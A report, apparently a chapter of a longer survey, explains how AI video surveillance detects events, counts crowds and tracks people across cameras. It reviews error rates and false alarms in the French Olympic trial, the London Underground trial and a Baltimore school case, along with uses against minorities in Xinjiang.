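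Detecting abandoned bags takes more steps. The method in *Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video* (2018) subtracts the usual background from each frame and then removes everything that is moving. Many of the static objects that remain are not luggage, so a second stage picks out the bags. An object usually counts as static if its centre stays within a small area for a set time, according to *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025).

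Crowds easily disrupt this process. If the rule allows 60 seconds and a passenger walks in front of the bag after 45, the tracker may treat the bag as a new object when it reappears and restart the clock. A bag that stays long enough may become part of the stored background and no longer be detected. Abandoned objects vary widely in shape, colour and texture, so a detector trained on a fixed set of objects may miss some, as *Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras* (2023) points out. False alarms can occur even when every step works, for example when the bag's owner is sitting just outside the picture.

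### Counting a crowd

In a dense crowd, people overlap too much for a detector to draw a box around each one. Most crowd counters instead estimate a density map, a method that *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) describes. To prepare the training pictures, people mark every head with a dot, and a program spreads each dot into a small blurred spot whose pixel values add up to one. Together, the spots form the density map, and a neural network learns to produce such maps from pictures. Adding up the values in a map gives the estimated number of people.

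The software sends an alert when the number of people it counts passes a limit. If a camera covers 200 square metres and the limit is four people per square metre, the software sends an alert when it counts more than 800 people.

Crowd-counting software often becomes much less accurate when the viewpoint, lighting, background or crowd density differs from its training images, according to *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026). *L2HCount* (2025) explains that networks trained on sparse crowds, which are easier to label, may count dense crowds badly because heads look tiny in them. This is a serious weakness because crowd alerts matter most when people are packed together.

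A crowd count is much easier to define than a fight. Two people who count the heads in a photograph will get nearly the same number, and the software's error is the difference between its number and theirs. To label a fight, they have to decide whether two teenagers pushing each other are playing or fighting, and when any fight began. "Suspicious behaviour" is even harder to define, because a man who looks into several parked cars may be a thief or may have forgotten where he parked, and the video may never show which.

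Even if the software counts people perfectly, someone has to decide how many are too many. The CNCDH raised this question about France's Olympic trial, in which "too high a density of people" was one of eight events that could trigger an alert.

### Recognising actions

Action recognition software takes a clip of a few seconds and gives a score to each action it was trained to detect, such as 0.82 for a fight and 0.05 for a fall. It sends an alert if a score passes a set threshold. The software can misclassify movements that look alike, such as a hug and a grapple, or a person sitting down quickly behind a bench and a person falling.

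Developers need many examples to train these networks, but marking the start and end of every event in long videos is slow. Many therefore label only the whole video, for instance as containing a robbery, and train the network to find the relevant part. The network may instead learn to detect other features that are common in robbery videos.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, examined detectors trained on UCF-Crime, a widely used collection of surveillance videos with 13 kinds of abnormal event. In footage where nothing abnormal happened, every detector's anomaly scores varied with the video's resolution and colour encoding. A detector like this could give one camera high scores all day because of its picture format.

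Whether an action is normal also depends on where it happens. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a boxing match, where punches are normal in the ring but not in the audience. Software that only recognises "fighting" can't distinguish between the two.

### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of actions. Developers train the software on ordinary footage from a camera, and it scores later footage by how much it differs from what is ordinary. In theory, it can flag an event that nobody thought to describe in advance.

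Rashidi (2026) tested a simple anomaly detector in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*. A neural network turned each frame into a list of numbers, much like a face template. The program then found the five most similar frames in the normal footage and averaged their cosine similarity to the frame being tested. The anomaly score was one minus that average, so a frame with an average similarity of 0.9 scored 0.1.

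Other systems reduce each person to a skeleton of joints. *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learn to reconstruct sequences of normal poses. When a person's movement is unlike these sequences, the network reconstructs it poorly and the anomaly score rises.

*YUTELA* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system that ran for 170 hours on 31 existing cameras at four public sites, including a market and a community college. The system detected people, tracked them, estimated their poses and then computed an anomaly score, so an error at one step could affect all the later ones. Alerts took 7 to 15 seconds on average, depending on the site and the type of event.

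Each of the 31 cameras had its own model, because normal activity differs from place to place. The system retrained the models 101 times in all, using recent footage that it judged to be normal. Retraining lets a model adapt when, for example, people start wearing winter coats. It could also teach the model that a harmful event is normal, if the event happens often enough and the system fails to recognise it the first few times. The researchers measured speed, retraining and delay in this deployment, but these measurements don't show how many alerts were correct.

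As Rashidi points out, a rare event is not necessarily a threat, and all these systems raise false alarms over harmless ones. The "anomalies" in the standard test videos include a bicycle on a footpath and a person running.

### Asking a model about the scene

A vision-language model takes video frames and a written instruction, and produces text. An operator can ask it whether anyone has collapsed, without collecting training videos of people collapsing. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the model first describes the clip. A second program then scores how well the description supports each label on a list, such as "fighting" or "normal", and picks the label with the highest score. The operator can look for a new kind of event by adding a label to the list.

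The team, which included a researcher from the Dutch police's AI laboratory, tested four models on RWF-2000, a set of real videos that show either a fight or normal activity. The models classified about 82% to 86% of the videos correctly, but their false positive rates ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. If the model with the lowest false positive rate checked a clip every ten seconds and made errors at the same rate, each camera would produce about 730 false alarms a day. In a separate test, showing the models a few worked examples improved accuracy on average but tended to increase false positives. Blurring faces to protect privacy also increased false positives, by 2 to 10.5 percentage points.

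Results vary greatly with the task. One model distinguished violent from non-violent videos with 94% accuracy, according to *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025). *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) tested models on a different set of videos, UCF-Crime, and the best one identified the type of crime correctly only 65% of the time.

These models can also miss obvious crimes. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a "normality bias", in which models describe a crime as something milder. It links this to training data in which ordinary scenes are far more common than crimes.

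Benschop and colleagues tested small open models, with at most eight billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, so their error rates are probably lower. But a city that wants to analyse video from thousands of cameras continuously may still choose a small model because it is cheaper to run.

### What the usual benchmark measures

Researchers usually report one number for a detector, the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve shows how the share of abnormal frames the detector flags rises with the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one:

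AUC = P(abnormal score > normal score) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose two abnormal frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal frames score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If each abnormal frame is paired with each normal frame, the abnormal frame has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise a huge number of false alarms because almost all street footage is normal. The table below shows this for a hypothetical camera whose software classifies each ten-second clip separately, or 8,640 clips a day. It assumes that the scores for normal and abnormal clips follow bell curves with the same spread.

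| AUC | False alarms per day if the software finds 90% of events | Share of events found with one false alarm per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2,570 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 1,280 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 190 | 35% |

Even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would miss about two thirds of events if the operator allowed only one false alarm a day.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar footage

Detectors do worse when the test is closer to real use. The table below shows results for each group of detectors on an easier and a harder test.

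| Detectors | Easier test | AUC | Harder test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trained on whole-video labels (Abdulaziz and Bondarev) | Frames from any UCF-Crime videos | 0.84–0.92 | Frames from the same video | 0.68–0.87 |
| Three based on language models, without special training (Mumcu and colleagues) | UCF-Crime | 0.80–0.85 | StreetScene, a single street | 0.49–0.56 |
| Three based on body poses (Rashvand and colleagues) | ShanghaiTech, a university campus | 0.81–0.87 | NWPUC, a harder dataset | 0.62–0.64 |
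| Simple comparison with normal frames, average (Rashidi) | Same dataset as the normal footage | 0.70 | Other datasets | 0.50 |

The first row shows how the choice of comparison can raise a detector's score. The standard test mostly compares frames from different videos, which rewards a detector for telling two recordings apart. On a real camera, it has to tell a robbery from the quiet minutes before it. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared frames only within each video, the score of VadCLIP, one of the 16, fell from 0.88 to 0.68. The same predictions scored 0.75 against labels that combined several people's judgements, so the result depends heavily on who decides when an event starts and ends. They also found that the test set of 290 videos was too small to confirm differences of half a percentage point, which researchers often claim as progress.

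StreetScene contains local offences such as jaywalking and illegal parking, which general models are unlikely to flag as unusual. Two methods trained on footage of that street reached 0.67. Mumcu and colleagues give a fourth language-based detector, VERA, an AUC of 0.00 because it labelled every frame normal. The formula above counts ties as half, so it would give VERA 0.5.

Rashidi's results on unfamiliar cameras were no better than guessing. More powerful image networks did not help. The network with the highest average score on familiar footage had the lowest on other datasets, probably because it had learned the details of one scene too well. At a threshold that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the detector wrongly flagged a median of about 26,400 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of familiar footage at ten frames a second, and 32,500 on unfamiliar footage. Merging flagged frames into separate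 alerts would help little when the software flags most of the footage. Rashidi deliberately used a plain detector without extra training, so more advanced systems should do better, but they need testing on new cameras too.

Operators respond to events, so Rashvand and colleagues also counted how many flagged events were real. They counted a flagged event as correct if it overlapped with a real event for at least 20% of their combined length. On ShanghaiTech, the best detector found 91% of events, and 65% of its flagged events were correct. On NWPUC, the detectors found 54% to 62% of events, and only about 10% of their flagged events were correct.

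Some errors came from flickering scores. If a score repeatedly crosses the threshold during a fight, the software issues several short alerts for one event. Smoothing one detector's scores raised the share of alerts that were correct from 65% to 69% on ShanghaiTech, but only from 9.6% to 10.1% on NWPUC, so most of the false alarms on NWPUC must have had other causes.

### The work of checking false alarms

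Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras and each produces only one false alarm a day. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking them all takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 staff hours, every day. That is more than ten people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

If 20 real events also happen each day and the software finds 18, about one alert in 557 is real. An operator who checks 960 alerts in a shift will see, on average, fewer than two real events. After a few weeks, the operator reasonably expects the next alert to be false. Glancing at it for five seconds saves time and is almost always harmless, but the operator can easily miss a real event that takes longer to recognise, and nothing on the screen will reveal the mistake.

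False alarms may also arrive together. A storm that sets off 1,000 cameras within a few minutes would give one person more than eight hours of alerts to check. Staff would have to skip some alerts, and might turn off the cameras that raise the most false alarms. Rashvand and colleagues cite studies in which police and security staff had little tolerance for false alarms and wanted stable alerts that took account of context.

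The CNCDH, by contrast, thought operators in the French trial would feel pressure to send officers to check even doubtful alerts, because the software kept a record of every one. Operators may defer to the software when there are few alerts and someone can later ask why they ignored one, but stop paying attention when there are thousands.

### Unequal treatment without identification

Software that never identifies anyone can still direct police towards some groups more than others. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that campaigns against algorithmic surveillance, argues that alerts for loitering, lying on the ground and gathering outside buildings fall mainly on people who beg, sleep or work on the street, and on young people who have no private place to meet. The group reports that Jaguar, a product of the French company Evitech, treats stopping often, being in a group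 and walking against the flow as suspicious. It bases its argument on the behaviour the software detects, without a count of the people flagged.

Better accuracy would not remove this inequality. Software could perfectly apply a rule that sends an alert for every 20 minutes someone stays in one place. A homeless man who sat near a bus stop for six hours would then cause 18 alerts, while a thousand commuters who each waited five minutes for a bus would cause none.

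Training data can add further bias. The CNCDH gives the example of software that learns to associate hoods with risk because many people wear them in its training videos of worrying incidents. It also warns that operators could target a group indirectly through the settings, for instance by choosing which type of vehicle to detect.

Detectors that use only skeletons do not judge clothes or skin colour. *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection* (2022) argues that this ensures fair decisions, based on what people do and not how they look. But groups also move differently. If the normal footage includes few wheelchair users or people with a limp, the software may score their movements as abnormal. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) suggests that one reason detectors flag some groups too often is that the data includes few of their members, though it studied photographs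 of faces and not behaviour in the street.

Detection software can also miss some groups of people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on images from driving datasets, and all of them missed children significantly more often than adults. Children tend to take up less of the picture. If the software used with platform cameras has the same weakness, it would be less likely to send an alert when a child crosses the yellow line than when an adult does.

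The CNCDH thinks it is almost impossible to identify the biases that event detection software has learned, but possible to detect discrimination in how authorities use it. To check for discrimination, a city could record whom officers approach after each alert and compare them with the people who normally use the area.

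## Event detection in public trials

Few public bodies publish how often their event detection software is right. France is an exception, because the law that allowed such software for the 2024 Paris Olympics also required an evaluation. A committee of outside experts, members of parliament and the bodies that used the software carried out the evaluation. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), covers 33 events between April and December 2024. The operators supplied the figures, and each used its own criteria for a correct alert.

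### What the French law allowed

The law of 19 May 2023 let certain public services run detection software on live footage until 31 March 2025. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
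- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements, such as a sudden rush
- too high a density of people
- fires

The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification and any link with other personal data. An alert could draw an operator's attention to a camera, but it could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. Operators had to train their staff, inform the public and log every alert, though people had no right to object to the analysis. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld these rules with reservations in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). One requires the prefect to end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

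The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part in the trial. They used about 800 cameras in some 70 places, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. The interior ministry chose the suppliers, so the three Paris operators all tested software from Wintics, and Cannes tested a product from Videtics. The ministry also excluded software that keeps learning from the footage it analyses.

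An alert gave the camera, time and type of event, but did not mark the person or object that triggered it. The SNCF preferred this because its staff then had to examine the picture without being steered by the software. The RATP would have liked a marker, which could have saved time and helped explain false alarms.

### Alerts and false alarms

The table gives the results that the operators broke down by type of event. The SNCF's figures cover six events over 56 days.

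| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 423 | 67% |
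| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics themselves, on the grounds that officers had not yet got used to the software.

The railway company SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but its other figures imply that at most 78% were. Of the 989 alerts, 714 were for intrusions, which leaves 179 intrusion alerts for the other five events. Even if all 179 were false, at least 54 of the Olympic intrusion alerts must also have been false. Adding the 168 false alarms for abandoned objects brings the number of false Olympic alerts to at least 222.

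Alerts counted as correct were often useless. During the Olympics, the SNCF counted 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects, but 81 of them were for cleaning equipment. It considered only 21 of the 270 object alerts (8%) relevant. Many correct intrusion alerts were for maintenance workers who were allowed to be on the tracks.

The operators hardly measured how many events the software missed. Measuring this requires someone to watch the same footage without the software's help, or to stage events and see whether an alert follows. The committee asked for staged tests, such as leaving a bag on a platform, but the operators rarely ran any. The RATP declined to simulate a crowd movement with its own staff in a closed station because it was unsure whether the law allowed this. The SNCF compared the alerts with its incident reports and found no event that the software should have caught. When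 overcrowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density was in a position to detect it.

### Why some events were easier to detect

Intrusion detection worked fairly well because the software only has to detect a person inside a boundary drawn on the picture. Most of the errors came from the boundary. A camera flattens the scene, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. The software also flagged passengers stepping out of trains, and at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne it mistook animals, insects and branches moving in the wind for intruders. Operators could reduce these errors by redrawing the zone, but knocking or moving the camera would misplace it again.

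Crowd density also has a clear definition, but its false alarm rate is low partly because operators often set a high limit, such as more than five people per square metre. At that setting, Cannes received no density alerts during its film festival. The SNCF's five Olympic density alerts were all correct, but five are too few to show how the software would perform in a dangerous crush. The software had difficulty counting tightly packed people, and cameras placed too close to a crowd did not capture whole bodies.

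Crowd movements were harder to define, because a group walking calmly in one direction can resemble a group running from something. The RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. Its only earlier alert of this kind came during a Taylor Swift concert. These results provide almost no evidence about whether the software would recognise a stampede.

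The software raised false alarms for abandoned bags when it failed to detect an owner who was sitting down, partly hidden by the luggage or dressed in the same colour as the floor. If a stranger stopped beside an abandoned bag, the software could treat the stranger as the owner because it was not allowed to tell people apart. It worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

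Of the SNCF's 168 false alarms for abandoned objects during the Olympics, station furniture caused 94, and things such as puddles and reflections caused 35. Staff had set up the software in good weather, before heavy rain fell and extra furniture arrived for the Games. The software also mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could trigger an alert, while the software missed some police weapons carried close to the body. By the Christmas market, the town had chosen lower cameras and better settings, and the software recognised soldiers' rifles and a toy weapon. It still confused weapons with bag straps and pushchairs. Even a perfect detector would find only visible weapons, and officers would then have very little time to act.

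Fire detection gave false alerts for flashing police lights, illuminated signs and the glare of the rising or setting sun on fountains. It gave four correct alerts in Paris, but nobody knows how many fires it missed. The committee judged its performance very unsatisfactory.

Fall detection performed just as badly. The software could not distinguish people who had collapsed from people who had chosen to sit or lie on the ground. In Paris it confused people with objects of a similar size, and in Cannes it once misidentified a pavement as a person. The Paris police dropped it after the preparatory tests, so the experiment provides no useful evidence that these products could get help to an injured person sooner.

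### From an alert to an intervention

Very few alerts led anyone to act. The RATP received 2,085 alerts in the three categories during the Olympics, and the staff who checked them passed 14 to the security control room. During the Paralympics, the Paris police recorded 55 alerts that prompted some action by the command room, but only one intervention on the ground, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. The SNCF made seven interventions over the whole experiment, nearly all for intrusions.

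The committee thought this was partly because so many officers were already on duty for the Games. At one stadium, the police had pointed a camera at a side entrance that other officers were guarding in person. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored an uninhabited area with no permanent patrol. Officers on bicycles could reach the area quickly, and the police used drones to check alerts. The SNCF applied similar reasoning when it chose stations, leaving out those that already had plenty of security staff and those where nobody could arrive in time.

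In Cannes, the software produced more alarms than officers could check. The 17 cameras generated 37,194 alarms during the 13-day film festival, or about two a minute, day and night. One municipal police officer was on duty per shift to deal with them. Officers processed 25,639 and left 11,555 unchecked. None of the processed alarms required anyone to go to the scene.

The town later raised the alert thresholds, chose its cameras more carefully and worked more closely with the supplier. Staff found the alerts more manageable, but officers went to check only one across all the town's events. That alert came from the Christmas market's funfair, where they found a blunt replica sword won at a stall.

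### The dispute over civil liberties

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the experiment, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or its use. It found no deployment outside the permitted purposes. It also found no discriminatory use, which it judged mainly by how operators had chosen events, stations and cameras. It criticised the notices telling the public about the software, which were often too small for passers-by to spot. During the Olympics, only 32 people opened the SNCF's web page about the experiment. The Paris police prefect published the order authorising the first Olympic deployment five days after signing it, which made the order harder to challenge in court before the software was in use.

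La Quadrature du Net and LDH, the French Human Rights League, told the committee that the software threatened fundamental freedoms. LDH argued that it processed biometric data because it could identify people by the way they walk. The committee replied that the software collected no data on gait and did not identify anyone. This answers LDH's objection for the products tested, but an operator who receives an alert can still follow the person by eye from one ordinary camera to the next, which the committee considered lawful.

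La Quadrature du Net's main objection was that the Olympics were a pretext for introducing a technology the state already intended to keep, and it feared that facial recognition would follow. This objection does not depend on how the 2024 software worked, and what operators wanted from the software gives it some support. SNCF video staff wanted it to search automatically for people in real time, an RATP employee wanted it to find unlicensed street vendors, and Paris police officers suggested using it at demonstrations. None of these uses was legal, and the committee found that operators held back when they were unsure of the rules. But their wishes show that pressure to relax those rules would come from the operators themselves.

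Public opinion was more favourable. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% supported software that spots risky situations without identifying anyone. Only about one in five said they knew exactly what the experiment was. When asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose cameras with AI.

*Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, a report by senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. Most events lasted only two or three days, and the operators had tried only two products. The senators favoured extending the experiment, partly because all four operators wanted to continue, and called for stronger safeguards and a clearer evaluation. They also reported that the data protection authority, the CNIL, had made nine checks and found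 that operators generally kept to the permitted event types, although its files were still open.

The weak results are a reason for another trial only if that trial uses staged tests to measure how many fires, falls or crushes the cameras miss, which the first trial did not do. Running the same software for longer without such tests would produce more alerts but leave the number of missed events unknown.

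### Extensions up to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security. The constitutional court struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure and left the government free to try again.

The bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps included an extension of the event detection trial. LDH's *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025) warned that the bill's security measures would seriously violate fundamental freedoms. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), opponents proposed deleting the extension. They argued that some towns were already using such software illegally, and that private companies wrote the algorithms without any real public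 control. According to the Sénat, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to keep the extension, with more ethical guidance for the staff involved.

The experiment's new end date fell before the Games the law is named after. La Quadrature du Net gives the date as 2027, while a speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee said 2028. The speaker defended the early date, arguing that an experiment should not go on for ever.

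A further extension followed within months, as part of a wider public order law known as RIPOST. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) records a debate on the law on 20 May 2026, and the constitutional court approved almost all of it that summer. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that article 50 allows the experiment to continue until 2030 and no longer limits it to events. Authorities may now use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Each authorisation can last three months, and authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

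In September 2026 the government had not yet published the list of eligible buildings, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue. La Quadrature du Net expects the surveillance to be almost permanent in practice. Whether it is will depend on how broad the ministers' list is and how strictly prefects review each renewal. The system is still legally an experiment, but a place at permanent risk could now have it for years. The 2024 evaluation mostly covered events lasting a few days.

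### Willesden Green station, London

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, tested a much wider range of detectors at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. The trial ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Most of what the public knows about it comes from documents that TfL released under freedom of information law, which *WIRED* magazine reported on in February 2024.

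The software checked footage from the station's existing cameras for people on the tracks or too close to the platform edge, crowding, fare evasion, weapons and aggressive behaviour. It also checked for wheelchairs, pushchairs and bicycles, so some alerts were meant to help staff assist passengers and others to help them enforce rules.

The trial produced more than 44,000 alerts, about 120 a day, and staff received some 19,000 of them in real time. The system could also warn staff about someone on the tracks, but most alerts, about 26,000, concerned fare evasion.

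The documents show that the software flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers. It also could not tell folding bicycles, which passengers may take on any train, from ordinary ones. TfL lacked enough examples of real aggression to train a detector, so the software looked for raised arms, a gesture people also make when waving to a friend. To test weapon detection, a police officer held a machete and a handgun in front of the cameras while the station was closed. This tested whether the software could recognise a weapon on display, but not how often it would raise a false alarm over an object such as an umbrella in a crowd.

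The counts that *WIRED* reported do not separate correct alerts from false alarms, so they give no error rate for any of the detectors. TfL also changed the privacy rules about six months into the trial. It had been blurring people's faces in the images, but it began to leave the faces of suspected fare dodgers visible and to keep those images for longer. The detector still did not identify anyone, but staff could now use its images to recognise repeat offenders, which made event detection a step towards identifying people.

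### A snack packet in Baltimore County

The most serious widely known false alarm of this kind came from a school system rather than a city camera network. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, US, uses software from the company Omnilert to look for guns in footage from its school cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and the software misidentified the packet as a gun because of how he held it.

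Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded it to the school system's safety team, which found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal had also received the alert but did not realise that the team had cancelled it, and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police station for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, and later showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

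Omnilert said that the process had worked as intended because people had checked the image quickly. The safety team corrected the software's mistake, but this did not stop the principal's report. The alert had gone to several people at once, and any of them could call the police without confirming that it was still active. Better image recognition would make such false alarms rarer. To keep the remaining ones from reaching armed officers, a school system could send alerts to the principal only after the safety team has confirmed them, or require whoever calls the police to check with that team first. The first option would delay any response to a real gun until the review was finished, while the second would let the principal start moving pupils to safety during the review.

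## Tracking people across cameras, and its use against protesters and minorities

One camera can show where a woman was at a certain time. If software finds her on other cameras, police can put the sightings in order and see where she went, whom she walked with and which building she entered.

### How sightings become a record of movement

Software can link sightings by face, appearance or gait. Face matching can connect pictures taken years apart, but it needs a fairly clear view of the face.

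Person re-identification matches people across cameras by their appearance. A neural network turns a picture of the whole body into a list of numbers that mostly reflects clothing, build and bags. This works from behind and at a distance, but it often fails once the person changes clothes. Gait recognition makes a template from a few seconds of walking. It can work when a mask hides the face, but a heavy bag or a new camera angle can change the result.

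The system stores the time and place of each match, which helps it rule out mistakes. If cameras four kilometres apart seem to show the same pedestrian within two minutes, at least one match is wrong. Times and places also narrow the search, because someone who leaves a station can only reach a few nearby cameras in the next minute.

As with a search for a jacket or a car, one clear face match or number plate is enough to identify the person in every linked sighting. A travel card can also identify them, and so can a phone, because few other phones will have been near the same six cameras at the same times.

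In 2020, Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer for a Russian digital rights group, bought a record of her own movements from someone selling illegal access to Moscow's cameras. She sent a photograph of herself and 16,000 roubles, about $200. Two days later she received a list of addresses where the cameras had detected her over the previous month, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported.

### How small errors add up along a route

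Suppose software follows a man by his clothes and picks the right person with probability p each time he moves to a new camera. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole route is correct after n moves is pⁿ.

| Chance of a correct match at each move | Whole route correct after 5 moves | After 20 moves | After 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
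| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

After a wrong match, the software follows a stranger. If it has a 98% chance of matching the man correctly each time he moves to another camera, an average of 3.7 of the 20 sightings would belong to someone else, assuming the software never returns to him by chance. If a clear view of his face let the software find him again after every five moves, the average would fall to about 1.2.

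If tracking software mistakenly adds sightings of someone else to a person's route, the false part can look convincing because the software selects sightings that fit the expected times and places. An investigator may see an unbroken line on a map leading to a protest the person never attended.

Police can avoid this chain of errors by searching each camera's footage separately for the man's face. A wrong match then adds one false sighting without affecting the other matches. But false sightings, like false alerts, increase with the number of faces searched.

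### Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Xinjiang platform

In 2005, China's Ministry of Public Security began building Skynet, a network of police cameras in cities. A second programme, Sharp Eyes, extended the idea to the countryside. A 2015 plan called for cameras to cover all key public areas by 2020 and for government bodies to share the footage. The authorities present both programmes as ways to prevent crime and keep public order.

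ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found that officials had ordered surveillance equipment everywhere from crowded cities to tiny hamlets, but described the coordination of the cameras as "partial at best" and their effectiveness as uncertain. This is a reason to doubt that police could then track any person anywhere in China.

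A newer study, Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), found the same surveillance architecture in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, supplied through networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. The study draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Kondi points out that such records document the state's own decisions, which victims' testimony and news reports cannot do. But a contract for 500 cameras doesn't show whether they all work or whom the police use them to find.

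Evidence of actual use comes mainly from leaks, software and witnesses. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The software made 500,000 checks in one month. It sorted people by ethnicity without needing to identify them.

In Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and vehicles. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officers use with the platform and examined its code in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officers received instructions through the app to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to someone else. The code shows what the platform could flag, but not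 how often it did so.

In one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. The bulletin doesn't show how many of the people listed were flagged because of a camera.

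China's government said the camps were vocational training centres that prevented terrorism and extremism. That aim would not explain why lawful habits were grounds for suspicion, or why nearly two thirds of the people on one week's list ended up in a camp.

ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes what happened to Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, at a shopping mall checkpoint in the summer of 2019. She scanned her identity card and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and guards pulled her aside. The system had apparently identified her correctly. She then remembered that outside her own police precinct she was supposed to say she had forgotten her card and act like a wealthy student from China's Han majority.

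### China's 2025 rules

Two sets of national rules took effect in 2025, one on facial recognition by public and private organisations and the other on cameras in public places.

| | Facial recognition measures (1 June 2025) | Public-security video regulations (1 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public places | Equipment must be necessary for public security and have clear signs | Cameras must be necessary for public security and have clear signs |
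| Registration | With the cyberspace administration, once the system stores 100,000 people's faces | With the local police, within 30 days of starting |
| Storage | No longer than necessary, unless other laws or regulations allow it | At least 30 days, then deletion once the footage has served its purpose |
| Exemptions | Research and development, and training algorithms | Some smaller sites need not register or follow the storage rule |
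| Enforcement | Cyberspace administrations, police and other data protection authorities | Police |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, also require an impact assessment before anyone uses the technology. Organisations must offer another way to prove identity if one would work equally well. These rules protect people whose gym or block of flats requires a face scan.

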